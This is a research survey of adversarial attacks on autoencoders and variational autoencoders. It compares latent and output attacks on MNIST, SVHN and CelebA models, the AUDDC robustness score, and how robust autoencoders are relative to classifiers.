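# Adversarial reconstructions and the robustness of latent representations in autoencoders

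## Autoencoders, latent codes and what it means to attack them

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, often an image, into a short list of numbers called the latent code, then rebuilds the input from that code. The rebuilt input is called the reconstruction. An adversarial reconstruction is the output when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input so that the network rebuilds something else. For example, the network might output a picture of a 2 when given a slightly altered 7 that any person would still read as a 7.

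Two groups developed attacks of this kind at about the same time. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, were impressed by how well autoencoders resisted the attacks compared with image classifiers. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, stressed that the attacks worked. The disagreement matters beyond security because many researchers use latent codes as representations, hoping that the code captures what is in the picture and drops the rest. If a barely visible change can replace one picture's code with another's, the code depends on the pixels in some way that has little to do with what the picture shows.

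### How an autoencoder makes its code

A handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of digits, measures 28 by 28 pixels. A network receives it as a list $x$ of 784 brightness values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The encoder turns $x$ into the latent code $z$, a shorter list. Tabacof and colleagues used 20 numbers for $z$, and Kos and colleagues used 50. The decoder turns $z$ back into 784 brightness values.

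In the simplest kind, the deterministic autoencoder, the same image always gives the same code. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make the squared error

$$\|x-\mathrm{decoder}(\mathrm{encoder}(x))\|^2$$

small on average over the training images. This is the squared difference between what went in and what came out, summed over all 784 pixels. No label enters into it, so nothing tells the network that this image is a 7. Twenty numbers cannot in practice carry everything about the image, and the code ends up keeping whatever lowers the pixel error most.

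The squared error also does not specify where the codes of different images should lie relative to one another. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the resulting latent space has no useful structure, and a code picked at random usually decodes to something meaningless.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, replaced the single code with a probability distribution over codes. In their model, the variational autoencoder or VAE, the encoder outputs 40 numbers for the 7 if the code has 20 dimensions: a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each dimension. Together these define a Gaussian, the encoder distribution $q(z|x)$. To get an actual code, the model draws standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon_j$ for each dimension and computes

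$$z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\epsilon_j.$$

Put the same 7 in twice and the two codes will differ a little, and so will the two reconstructions. (Kos and colleagues mostly skip the draw in their experiments and decode the mean.)

The decoder now defines a distribution too, $p(x|z)$, which gives the probability of each possible image for a given code. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

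The first term rewards good reconstructions. If $p(x|z)$ is a Gaussian with fixed variance $s^2$ around the decoder's output, this term is the negative squared error divided by $2s^2$, averaged over draws of $z$, plus a constant. For purely black-and-white digits, Tabacof and colleagues used a separate probability for each pixel. The second term subtracts a KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the encoder distribution is from the prior $p(z)$, which for every image is the same Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension.

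With Gaussians on both sides the KL divergence has an exact formula. Each dimension contributes

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\big).$$

A dimension with $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$ for every image adds nothing to the KL penalty, but it also gives the decoder no information about the input image. A dimension with $\mu_j=2$ and $\sigma_j=0.1$ keeps sampled values close to 2 and adds about 3.8 nats to the penalty.

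*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains how the KL term affects the layout of the codes. It treats each latent dimension as a noisy channel. The encoder can send more information through the channel only by spreading the means of different images further apart or by shrinking the standard deviations, and both increase the KL term. So the encoder distributions of different images tend to overlap, and a code drawn for one image might as easily have come from a neighbour. Mixing up a 7 and a 2 adds much more pixel error than mixing up two similar 7s, so the loss is lowest when images that look alike are next to each other. The overlap is also why VAE outputs are often blurry, since the best the decoder can do there is output an average of the images involved.

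Training runs the decoder on codes scattered around each mean, so a change to the input that moves the mean by less than the usual scatter should do little harm. But the objective is computed only on training images. It sets no direct limit on how far the mean can move when someone slightly changes the pixels of one of those images, and attackers exploit the absence of that limit.

Two variants of the VAE come up repeatedly in this field. The β-VAE (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, *Beta-VAE*, 2017) multiplies the KL term by a constant β, usually greater than 1, which tends to make the code more orderly but the reconstructions poorer. With β = 1 it is the ordinary VAE. A hierarchical VAE splits the latent variables into several groups and draws each group conditional on the earlier ones. *NVAE* (Vahdat and Kautz, 2020) used such a model for images of up to 256 by 256 pixels, with the first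 groups holding large-scale structure and the later ones fine detail.

Burgess and colleagues illustrated what "orderly" means with a toy experiment, training an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE on pictures of a single soft-edged spot that varied only in position. The ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latent dimensions, and in some parts of its latent space a tiny step in the code made the spot jump. The β-VAE, with β = 150, used two dimensions, and small steps in the code moved the spot by small amounts. This shows smoothness in the decoder but leaves open how smoothly the encoder responds to changes in the pixels.

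If the KL term is weighted too heavily, the encoder distribution can approach the prior for every image, and in the limit the code carries no information. A decoder powerful enough to model the data without the code can lead to the same outcome, known as posterior collapse. No attack can change the reconstruction of such a model, because the reconstruction no longer depends on the input. A robustness score therefore means little without a measure of reconstruction quality.

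### From wrong labels to wrong reconstructions

Attacks on autoencoders developed from work on classifiers, networks that assign an image to one of a fixed set of classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err, although to a person it still resembles a valid input. In the best-known case, the classifier GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise, the photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

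An autoencoder has no label to flip. Its output is a whole image, so the attacker picks a target image $t$, say a 2, and looks for a distortion $d$ such that

$$\mathrm{decoder}(\mathrm{encoder}(x+d))\approx t$$

while $x+d$ still looks like the original 7.

The distortion $d$ has to be small because an attacker who could make it as large as they liked could set $d=t-x$. The input would then be the 2 itself, and a network that rebuilt it as a 2 would be working correctly. Experimenters therefore either penalise the size of $d$ during the search or cap it, and the cap is called the perturbation budget. What a given budget allows depends on the norm, the rule for measuring size. If the attacker changes every pixel of the 7 by 0.1, the largest single change (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) is 0.1, but the Euclidean length of the same distortion (the $\ell_2$ norm) is 2.8, which is 0.1 times the square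 root of 784. A budget of 0.1 would therefore allow this distortion under the $\ell_\infty$ norm but not under the $\ell_2$ norm.

Success is also a matter of degree. A reconstruction can fall halfway between a 7 and a 2, or be just a smudge, and Tabacof and colleagues note that there is no clear-cut criterion for when an attack on an autoencoder has worked. Kos and colleagues avoid this problem by using a trained classifier to assign the reconstruction to a class. The class doesn't have to be the digit, since by their account a forger might want the same digit in different handwriting.

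The attack described so far is targeted, meaning the attacker wants one chosen output. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the reconstruction as bad as possible, whatever it shows.

The attacker also chooses where to measure progress while searching for $d$. In an output attack, the attacker runs the whole network at every step and compares reconstructions. In a latent attack, the attacker runs only the encoder, encoding the 2 once and then adjusting $d$ until the code of the distorted 7 matches the code of the 2 (or, in the untargeted version, until it is far from the code of the undistorted 7). The attacker can ignore the decoder because it receives only the code, so if the distorted 7 and the 2 have the same code, they have the same reconstruction. Tabacof and colleagues chose the latent attack after their output attacks had only blurred the picture, while Kos and colleagues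 used both.

In a VAE, a successful attack also shows that the encoder is inconsistent with the decoder. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder. Given an image, it should return the codes from which the decoder could plausibly have produced that image. The distorted 7 is still very close to the original in pixel values. If the decoder reproduces the original well, the codes that best explain the distorted image are still codes for a 7, but the encoder returns codes for a 2. The encoder is therefore wrong even when judged only against its own decoder. It is a single network that has to handle every possible input in one pass, and it was trained only on ordinary images.

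### What the attacker knows, and who gets hurt

Attacks on autoencoders usually assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its weights but changes only the input. The attacker can calculate how a slight change to each of the 784 pixels would move the code, shift all the pixels a little in the direction that helps the attack, and repeat. This setting is useful for measuring how far a small distortion can move a latent code in the worst case, but it may overstate the danger to a system whose owner keeps the weights secret.

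A classifier's wrong decision can harm someone, but the reason to attack an autoencoder is less obvious, because it only returns roughly what it received. Kos and colleagues give a scenario in which two people use the same VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but no control over the bytes that pass between the two. But they can put an adversarial picture of a kitten on a web page, where the sender finds it, encodes it and sends the code. The receiver then decodes a different image that the attacker chose, such as a request to send money to a bank account.

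The sender and receiver can also be the same person at different times, as when someone compresses images to disk and opens them months later. A surveillance system that stores video as latent codes might pass the attacker's chosen footage on to later analysis. The attack works only if nobody checks the reconstruction first, because a sender who ran the decoder before transmitting would notice that the kitten was gone. Kos and colleagues offered this scenario as motivation and did not attack a deployed system, although neural compression schemes already existed when they wrote.

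In all of these cases the attacker changes only the input, and the target is the autoencoder's own reconstruction. Attacks that alter the latent code directly are a different subject, since anyone who can set the code can get any image the decoder can produce, whatever the encoder is like. Attacks that use an autoencoder to fool some other model are also a different subject, as the autoencoder may be working as designed. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does both. It encodes a photograph with the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion, edits the code, and decodes it into a picture that separate image classifiers get wrong.

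## Experiments that steer a reconstruction to a chosen target

The closest forerunner of the attacks on autoencoders was an experiment on the inner layers of a classifier. On the way from an image to a label, a classifier computes a list of numbers at each of its layers, much as an encoder computes a code. Earlier attackers had gone after the label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, went after one of the lists. They took a source image $x$ and a second image $t$, which they called the guide, and searched for an altered source $x'$ whose numbers at some layer $l$ matched the guide's:

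$$\min_{x'}\ \|f_l(x')-f_l(t)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty<\epsilon.$$

Here $f_l$ gives the activations at layer $l$, and $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel. They mostly used a cap of 10 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, and found changes within that cap very hard to see in photographs.

Sabour and colleagues ran their main test on Caffenet, a network that classifies photographs, using a layer near its end with 4,096 numbers. Across 100 random pairs, Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 cases and never the source's, although the search did not use labels. With the same cap, the altered image's distance from the guide at that layer was, on average, about 12% of the original distance between source and guide. Sabour and colleagues used a separate technique to turn the numbers back into pictures, and the pictures from the deeper layers looked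 like the guide. This comes close to an adversarial reconstruction, except that nobody had trained Caffenet to keep the information needed to rebuild its input.

The attack worked about as well on an untrained network. When they filled Caffenet with random orthonormal weights, the distance at that layer again fell to about 12%, so they suggested that the network's structure may be part of the cause. But they reported failures on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters. With a small network trained on MNIST, the dataset used in the first autoencoder experiments, the method worked for some digits, but for others they had to loosen the cap until traces of the guide were visible.

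### The latent attack step by step

Tabacof and colleagues did to an encoder what Sabour and colleagues had done to Caffenet. To make an autoencoder rebuild a 7 as a 2, they solved

$$\min_{d}\ \Delta(z_a,z_t)+C\,\|d\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L\le x+d\le U,\qquad z_a=\mathrm{encoder}(x+d).$$

Here $z_t$ is the code of the 2, and $\Delta$ measures how different the two codes are. $L$ and $U$ are the pixel values for black and white, so no pixel can leave the range of a real picture.

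The search begins with a distortion close to zero. A standard optimiser then adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce the sum. The constant $C$ sets how heavily distortion counts in that sum. If $C$ is very large, the search barely changes the 7 and the code barely moves, while a $C$ close to zero allows the search to distort the picture freely to reach the code of the 2.

For deterministic autoencoders, the Euclidean distance between the two codes served as $\Delta$. For VAEs, Tabacof and colleagues got better results with the KL divergence between the two encoder distributions. Tabacof (2017), in *Exploring Adversarial Images in Deep Neural Networks*, the master's dissertation that grew out of this work, gives the direction (from the target's distribution to the adversarial one) and squares the penalty on $d$. Each latent dimension then contributes

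$$\log\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t^2+(\mu_a-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}-\frac12$$

to $\Delta$, where $\mu_a,\sigma_a$ belong to the distorted 7 and $\mu_t,\sigma_t$ to the 2.

Suppose the two means differ by 1 in some dimension. If both standard deviations are 0.1, that dimension adds 50 nats to the KL divergence. If both are 1, it adds only half a nat. The search therefore mainly reduces differences in the dimensions where the encoder is precise, which carry the most information about the picture. The Euclidean distance between the means would be the same in both cases.

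The search can also reduce the divergence without moving the mean. In the 50-nat case, raising $\sigma_a$ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the divergence to 2.3 nats. The codes drawn from such a wide Gaussian would scatter, and few would decode to the target. Tabacof and colleagues averaged 100 draws for every measurement on a VAE, which would expose an attack of that kind.

### A steady price for getting closer

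With a classifier, an attacker can adjust $C$ until the label only just flips, but an autoencoder has no label to flip. Tabacof and colleagues considered a hard cap on the distortion, as Sabour and colleagues had used, but found that it left the reconstructions too far from their targets. Instead, they ran the attack with 100 values of $C$, from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{20}$, on each of 25 random pairs of images. They did this for MNIST and for SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house numbers. The MNIST models were fully connected networks, and the SVHN models were convolutional, with codes of 100 numbers.

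Each run gives one point on a graph. The horizontal axis is the size of the distortion, divided by the distance between the two original pictures. The vertical axis shows how far the reconstruction still is from the target. Writing $r_a$, $r_x$ and $r_t$ for the reconstructions of the distorted input, the original and the target, the two coordinates are

$$\frac{\|d\|}{\|t-x\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\|r_a-t\|-\|r_t-t\|}{\|r_x-t\|-\|r_t-t\|}.$$

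Without an attack, the point is at (0, 1). The vertical coordinate is 0 when the reconstruction is as close to the target as the model's reconstruction of the target itself.

In an example with invented numbers, the 7 and the 2 are 10 units apart. The model's reconstruction of the 7 is 9 units from the 2, and its reconstruction of the 2 is 3 units from the 2. An attack that adds a distortion of length 4 to the 7 gives a reconstruction 6 units from the 2. The point for this attack lies at 4/10 = 0.4 on the horizontal axis and (6 − 3)/(9 − 3) = 0.5 on the vertical axis. The attack has achieved half the possible reduction in distance with 40% of the distortion needed to turn the 7 into the 2.

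Tabacof and colleagues found that the reconstruction moved towards the target nearly in proportion to the distortion added to the input. They had hoped to find a point where slightly more distortion would suddenly turn the reconstruction into the target. The small distortions that fool classifiers left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. The nearly linear relationship ended at a bend they called the hinge, where the code of the distorted input had become practically equal to the target's, and distortion beyond that point brought the reconstruction no closer to the target.

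The position of the hinge measures how well a model resists the attack. The hinge always came well before 1, so some inputs had the target's code even though they were closer to the original than the target was. VAEs resisted slightly better than deterministic autoencoders, and models trained on MNIST resisted much better than models trained on SVHN.

A simple baseline for the attack is to fade the original image into the target, which requires no optimisation. A blend of 60% 7 and 40% 2 has a distortion of 0.4, and if the autoencoder reconstructs blends as blends, about 0.6 of the original distance to the target remains. Fading therefore traces a roughly straight line from the top left corner of the graph to the bottom right, with its hinge at 1. The latent attack also traced a nearly straight line but reached the bottom at a lower distortion. The difference between the two lines is what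 the attacker gained by knowing the encoder.

In his dissertation, Tabacof called the roughly linear trade-off between distorting the input and approaching the target fortunate. He contrasted it with optical illusions, in which a small change of shape or colour can trigger the whole effect. He left open why the slope is steeper for some models than for others. He and his co-authors also ran the same protocol on classifiers and found a similar linear relationship in the logits, the values from which the final probabilities are computed. They interpreted this as support for an existing theory that networks are easy to attack because they behave almost linearly.

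Sabour and colleagues, however, found evidence of nonlinearity in Caffenet. They replaced the network with its best linear approximation around the source image and repeated their search. When measured in the real network, the resulting images stayed at 80% or more of the original distance from the guide, while the ordinary search reached 50% or less at most of the layers they tried. A straight line on Tabacof's graph doesn't show that the encoder is linear, because each point is the end of a separate search. The points can fall on a line even if the encoder is quite nonlinear along the path of each search.

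### Latent and output attacks on the same model

In the plainest form of the output attack, the attacker solves

$$\min_{d}\ \Delta(r_a,t)+C\,\|d\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L\le x+d\le U,\qquad r_a=\mathrm{decoder}(\mathrm{encoder}(x+d)),$$

where $\Delta$ is now a distance between images. Tabacof and colleagues got only blurred pictures from an attack of this type. Kos and colleagues made it work, at least on some data.

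Their main model was the VAE-GAN, a VAE trained alongside a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell reconstructions from real images. The decoder is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, and its reconstructions are sharper than a plain VAE's. They used long latent codes, with 1,024 numbers for SVHN and 2,048 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

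For the latent attack, they measured the Euclidean distance between the mean codes. For the output attack, they reused the VAE's training loss, including its KL term, but replaced the original picture in the reconstruction term with the model's own reconstruction of the target. This reconstruction is easier to reach than the target itself because the decoder can certainly produce it. In both attacks, a constant λ replaced $C$, and the optimiser ran for 1,000 steps. They fixed λ for each MNIST and SVHN attack, so each result describes one point on a trade-off like the one Tabacof and colleagues traced. The distortions below are mean Euclidean lengths for MNIST and SVHN. The two CelebA figures use a λ of 0.5 for the latent attack and 0.75 for the output attack.

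| Dataset | Distortion, latent attack | Distortion, output attack | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.96 | 3.68 | About equally successful |
| SVHN | 2.80 | 2.36 | About 85 convincing zeros in 100 for the latent attack, about 5 for the output attack |
| CelebA | 9.78 | 8.98 | Better for the output attack, judged by eye |

On MNIST the latent attack needed less distortion for about the same result. It was also three times faster, since the search skips the decoder. On SVHN it did much better than the output attack, but it also used almost 20% more distortion, which makes the comparison a little unfair. The extra distortion is unlikely to explain a gap of 85 to 5, but we can't tell from the experiment how well the output attack would have done with a smaller λ. On CelebA the output attack gave better pictures with less distortion. Kos and colleagues nevertheless concluded that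 the latent attack consistently did best, which fits their results on MNIST and SVHN but not on CelebA.

They scored each attack with a classifier that takes the latent code as input, so they first had to encode the adversarial reconstruction again. They measured how often the predicted digit changed, and how often it changed to the target. The classifier depends on the same encoder that the attack has just fooled, which is one reason to trust it less than visual inspection. For SVHN images steered towards 0, the success rate of latent attacks was between 48% and 71% according to the classifier, depending on the original digit, and about 85% according to visual inspection.

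Success rates varied a lot with the digits involved. In one version of the latent attack, the target was the average code of all training images of a digit. This attack turned 1s into the chosen digit 97% to 100% of the time, but 0s only 11% to 65% of the time. An attacker can also choose which images to average in order to build a target for which no picture exists, such as a digit with a particular slant.

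On MNIST, Kos and colleagues reported success rates for the latent attack and the output attack that match to two decimal places in all 90 combinations of original and target digit. They called this expected because the target images were the same. But the two attacks used different losses and produced different average distortions, so a copying mistake seems more likely. Their other MNIST results still support the weaker claim that both attacks work.

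To check that the distortions did more than add clutter, the researchers also added random noise to MNIST digits. The reconstructions hardly changed, so the damage depends on the distortion's direction and not just its size. However, they matched the noise in size to a one-step attack made through an added classifier. Matching it to the latent attack would have been more informative.

An untargeted version of the latent attack usually produced an unreasonable picture, because nothing limits how far apart two codes can get. Later researchers avoid this problem by fixing a perturbation budget in advance. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) uses budgeted latent and output attacks as its baselines, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the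 same two kinds of attack on the autoencoders inside detectors of AI-generated images.

The output attack failed for Tabacof and colleagues but succeeded for Kos and colleagues, and the reason is unclear. Kos and colleagues wrote that the failed attack sounded similar to their own, but that Tabacof and colleagues had not explained the exact set-up. The two teams also used different models, and nobody has repeated the failed attack with one difference removed at a time. Still, the results are closer than they sound, because the output attack of Kos and colleagues also mostly failed on SVHN.

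Blur might also result from a search that stalls early. A blurry image halfway between the original and the target is closer to the target in pixel distance than a clean copy of the original, so producing one improves the search's score. A latent attack is scored on how close the code is to that of a real picture, so blurring the reconstruction does not in itself improve the score.

### One score for the whole curve

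*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) reports usable results from both the output attack and the latent attack on several models. Two of the three researchers had been on the team whose output attack failed earlier. On ordinary VAEs, the output attack was nearly as strong as the latent attack. The earlier failure therefore probably came from how they had run the search, since VAEs offered no special protection against the output attack.

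They were also unhappy with how the field measured success. The graphs of Tabacof and colleagues show the full results, but a reader has to compare them by eye. The classifier of Kos and colleagues gives a number, but it needs labelled data and only checks whether the reconstruction belongs to the right class, so an attack that aims for a particular 2 and produces a different 2 still counts as a success.

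They summarised each pair of images by the area under the distortion-distortion curve, or AUDDC. To compute it, they join the points on the graph with straight lines, using the same normalised axes as before, and measure the area underneath. If the reconstruction doesn't change whatever the attacker does, the curve runs along the top and the area is 1. If a tiny distortion is enough to reach the target, the curve drops at once and the area is close to 0. They had tried other summaries, such as the slope of a fitted line, and chose the AUDDC because it agreed best with their own impression of which models resisted.

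Blending one image into the other gives a straight line from corner to corner, with an area of 0.5, so a score well above 0.5 suggests that the search did worse than blending. If the curve instead falls in a straight line to a hinge at $h$ and stays at the bottom, the area is $h/2$. A score of 0.25 then corresponds to a hinge at 0.5, meaning that the attacker needs a distortion half as large as the difference between the two images.

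Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran a much larger experiment than the earlier ones. They varied the dataset (MNIST, SVHN or CelebA), the model, the length of the code and the attack, which gave 72 combinations. They tested each combination on 20 pairs of images with 51 values of $C$, and averaged 128 attempts for each point on the curves.

Besides a plain VAE and a convolutional one, they tested DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds its reconstruction in steps. At each step, the encoder takes the input and the remaining error in the reconstruction, and produces another piece of code, which the decoder uses to add to the reconstruction. Tabacof and colleagues had suggested two years earlier that this feedback might make DRAW harder to attack. DRAW can also use an attention mechanism, which restricts reading and writing at each step to a small window, 8 by 8 pixels for MNIST. The table gives the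 AUDDC multiplied by 100 and averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

The output attack cuts the score of DRAW with attention and 16 steps to half its value under the latent attack. The latent attack alone would suggest that this model is almost impossible to steer. Without attention, the score falls even more steeply, from 75 to 26, about the same as a plain VAE.

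DRAW's score of 95 must partly reflect a failure of the attacker's search. One of the 51 values of $C$ was zero, which puts no penalty on distortion. The attacker could then give the model the target picture itself, and a model that reconstructs well would rebuild it. A search that works should therefore find at least one point near the bottom of the graph. With a score of 95, the curve stays near the top almost everywhere, so the search must have missed solutions that existed. One possible reason is that the gradient, which the optimiser uses to change the pixels, carried too little usable information back through 16 steps of painting.

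Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the recurrence and the attention of DRAW both add resistance, and the scores averaged over the two attacks support this. But an attacker with full access to the model would use whichever attack works better, so the lower score in each row matters more than the average. Going from 1 step to 16 without attention raises the lower score only from 19 to 26, which matches the plain VAE. Adding attention raises it more, from 19 to 33 with 1 step and from 26 to 47 with 16 steps.

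Even the score of 47 is only an upper limit, since it comes from the better of two attacks and a third might do better. It also covers datasets with very different scores. Under the output attack, DRAW with attention and 16 steps scored 69 on MNIST but 34 on SVHN and 40 on CelebA. The MNIST score is above the level of simple fading, which suggests that the output attack also searched poorly there.

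### Why one team saw resistance and the other vulnerability

The two original teams judged success differently. Tabacof and colleagues compared their attacks with those on classifiers, where a person can hardly tell the distorted picture from the original, and judged a reconstruction by its distance from one particular target image. The attacks were poor by that standard. Kos and colleagues required only that a person could still recognise the original class in the distorted picture, and counted an attack as successful if the reconstruction showed the class they wanted.

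The distortions in the successful attacks were mostly visible. On MNIST, the latent attack of Kos and colleagues changed pixels by a root-mean-square of about 0.105, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sabour and colleagues capped the change to any single pixel in their photographs at the equivalent of 0.039, so their distortions were less than half as strong. In a sample of 12 SVHN images that Kos and colleagues steered towards 0, the model rebuilt 11 as zeros. But 2 of the 12 distorted inputs already looked like zeros to a person, and another 2 could pass for either the original digit or a zero. Those four cases are weak evidence against the encoder, because the inputs did look at least partly like zeros.

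Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues looked at randomly chosen pairs from each dataset and found no attack that reconstructed the target well without immediately visible distortion of the input. The evidence from all three papers agrees on this point, but how much a visible distortion matters remains in dispute.

Visible noise matters little for the kitten on the web page, because the sender only has to like the picture enough to pass it on, and a grainy kitten may be good enough. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues imagined a harder case for the attacker, in which a contract turns into a different contract in transmission. People read contracts closely, so noise in the image might make them suspicious.

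If the concern is whether latent codes capture what a picture shows, an attack that adds visible noise still counts against the encoder, because a person still reads a speckled 7 as a 7. In the encoder's favour, the reconstruction changed steadily as the distortion grew. Small distortions in these experiments moved it only a little, and nobody found the sudden jump that Tabacof and colleagues had looked for.

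Image size may explain part of the resistance. Caffenet takes about 155,000 numbers per image, so a cap of 0.039 on the change to each number allows a distortion with a Euclidean length of about 15. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and the same cap allows a length of only 1.1, well short of the 2.96 that the latent attack used on average. That would fit the trouble Sabour and colleagues had with handwritten digits, where no autoencoder was involved. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found SVHN easier to attack than CelebA, even though CelebA's images had more pixels.

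## Direct comparisons with supervised classifiers

Tabacof and colleagues based their claim that autoencoders are "much more robust" than classifiers on attacks against both. For the classifiers, they used the same datasets and search but replaced the target image with a target class. They varied the constant $C$ as before and recorded the size of each distortion and the probabilities that the classifier gave to the original and target classes.

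Unlike the reconstructions, the probabilities barely changed at first and then swapped almost all at once. The team had hoped to find this sudden jump in autoencoders. But the jump disappeared when they plotted the logits, which changed almost in proportion to the distortion, much as the reconstructions had.

### Why the probability jumps

A classifier computes one logit for each class. To get probabilities, it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. With two classes, the probability of the first depends only on the gap $g$ between the two logits:

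$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

Suppose that, for a picture of a 7, a classifier's logit for "7" is 6 higher than its logit for "2", and each unit of distortion reduces this gap by 2.

| Distortion | Logit gap | Probability of "7" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.9975 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 6 | −6 | 0.0025 |

The gap falls at a constant rate, but the first two units of distortion lower the probability by only 12 percentage points, while the next two lower it by 76.

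Tabacof and colleagues concluded that this last step of the classifier helps the attacker, because a modest change in the logits near the crossing point produces a large change in probability. However, this step can't explain why a small distortion is enough to change the label, because the label is the class with the largest logit, and converting logits to probabilities never changes which one is largest. Doubling every logit in the example would make the jump steeper, with probabilities of 0.98 at a distortion of 2 and 0.02 at a distortion of 4, but the label would still flip at 3. The amount of distortion the attacker needs depends on the initial gap between the logits and how quickly the distortion closes it.

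### One threshold against a whole picture

An attacker can fool a classifier by pushing one number, the logit gap, below zero. Making an autoencoder output a particular picture requires getting 784 pixel values right on MNIST, or 3,072 on SVHN. The attacker can do this by matching the picture's latent code, but that still means matching 20 or 100 numbers.

As a toy example, suppose an encoder maps each image to a code of two numbers. An image of a 7 has the code (0, 0), the target image of a 2 has the code (4, 3), and one unit of distortion can move the code by one unit in any direction. A classifier labels the image a "2" whenever the first number in its code is above 2. Changing the label then takes a distortion just over 2, while matching the target's code takes a distortion of 5. The reconstruction looks about two and a half times as robust as the label, although both depend on the same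 encoder.

If a classifier and a decoder share an encoder, any input with the same code as the target also gets the target's label. Changing the label to the target's therefore never requires a larger perturbation than matching the code, and will usually require a smaller one. Tabacof and colleagues attacked separate networks, so their result doesn't automatically follow. But their two definitions of success would have made the autoencoder look more robust even if the networks had been equally sensitive.

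They could also have used a looser definition for the autoencoder. If someone names the digit in each of a series of reconstructions that change steadily from a 7 to a 2, their answers will switch somewhere in the middle. The usual measure for classifiers, the largest distortion that leaves the output unchanged, doesn't work for VAEs either, because a VAE's output varies from one draw to the next even without an attack.

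Attacks on classifiers and autoencoders can at least be compared by the size of their distortions. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) reports single-step attacks on small MNIST classifiers. In the undefended networks, distortions with an average Euclidean length of 1.5 cut accuracy from 89% to 9%. The latent attack of Kos and colleagues on an MNIST autoencoder used distortions with an average length of 2.96, about twice as much. The comparison is rough because the classifiers had learned from just 1,000 images and any wrong label counted as a success, while Kos and colleagues aimed at a chosen digit and did not look for the smallest distortion that would work. Still, a factor of two is much less than "much more robust" suggests, and the stricter definition of success could account for it.

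### Reading a label from the code

Kos and colleagues ran an attack that allows a fairer comparison, because the label and the reconstruction came from the same encoder. They froze a VAE-GAN trained on MNIST and trained a small classifier to identify digits from their 50-number codes with 98% accuracy. Then, without using the decoder, they searched for distortions that made this classifier output a chosen digit.

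The attack made the classifier answer with the target digit nearly every time. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% for nine of the ten target digits and to 2% for the other. The reconstructions were much less convincing when Kos and colleagues ran them through the encoder and classifier again.

- When the target was 0, between 29% and 90% of the reconstructions counted as zeros, depending on the original digit.
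- When the target was 4, none counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5.
- When the target was 8, between 59% and 97% still counted as the original digit, although the classifier had read an 8 from every one of the attacked codes.

The latent attack aimed at the average code of each digit succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases for 0 and in 54% to 100% for 4. The classifier attack failed even though its distortions were larger, with an average length of 3.36 compared with 2.96 for the latent attack.

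The toy example shows how this can happen. A search that optimizes only for the label keeps increasing the first number of the code, which raises the classifier's confidence. At (10, 0) the classifier labels the code a 2 with very high confidence, but the code is 6.7 units from the real 2 at (4, 3), further away than the original 7 was. Both the classifier and the decoder were trained only on the codes of real digits, so their outputs elsewhere in the latent space are unreliable. Kos and colleagues gave much the same explanation, noting that the classifier sometimes gave wrong labels with high confidence to codes far from those of its training data.

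A wrong label from a classifier is weak evidence that a latent code now represents a different picture, because the classifier needs only the features that separate ten digits, while the decoder uses the whole code. An unchanged label does not show that the code still represents the same picture either, because a code can change a great deal while its label stays the same.

Many detectors of AI-generated images consist of a frozen, general-purpose image encoder with a small classifier on top. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports that these detectors performed well when the attacker only disrupted the encoder's output features. They did much worse when the attacker trained a linear layer on top of the encoder and optimised the distortion through it, because this directed the search towards changes that would affect a classifier's output.

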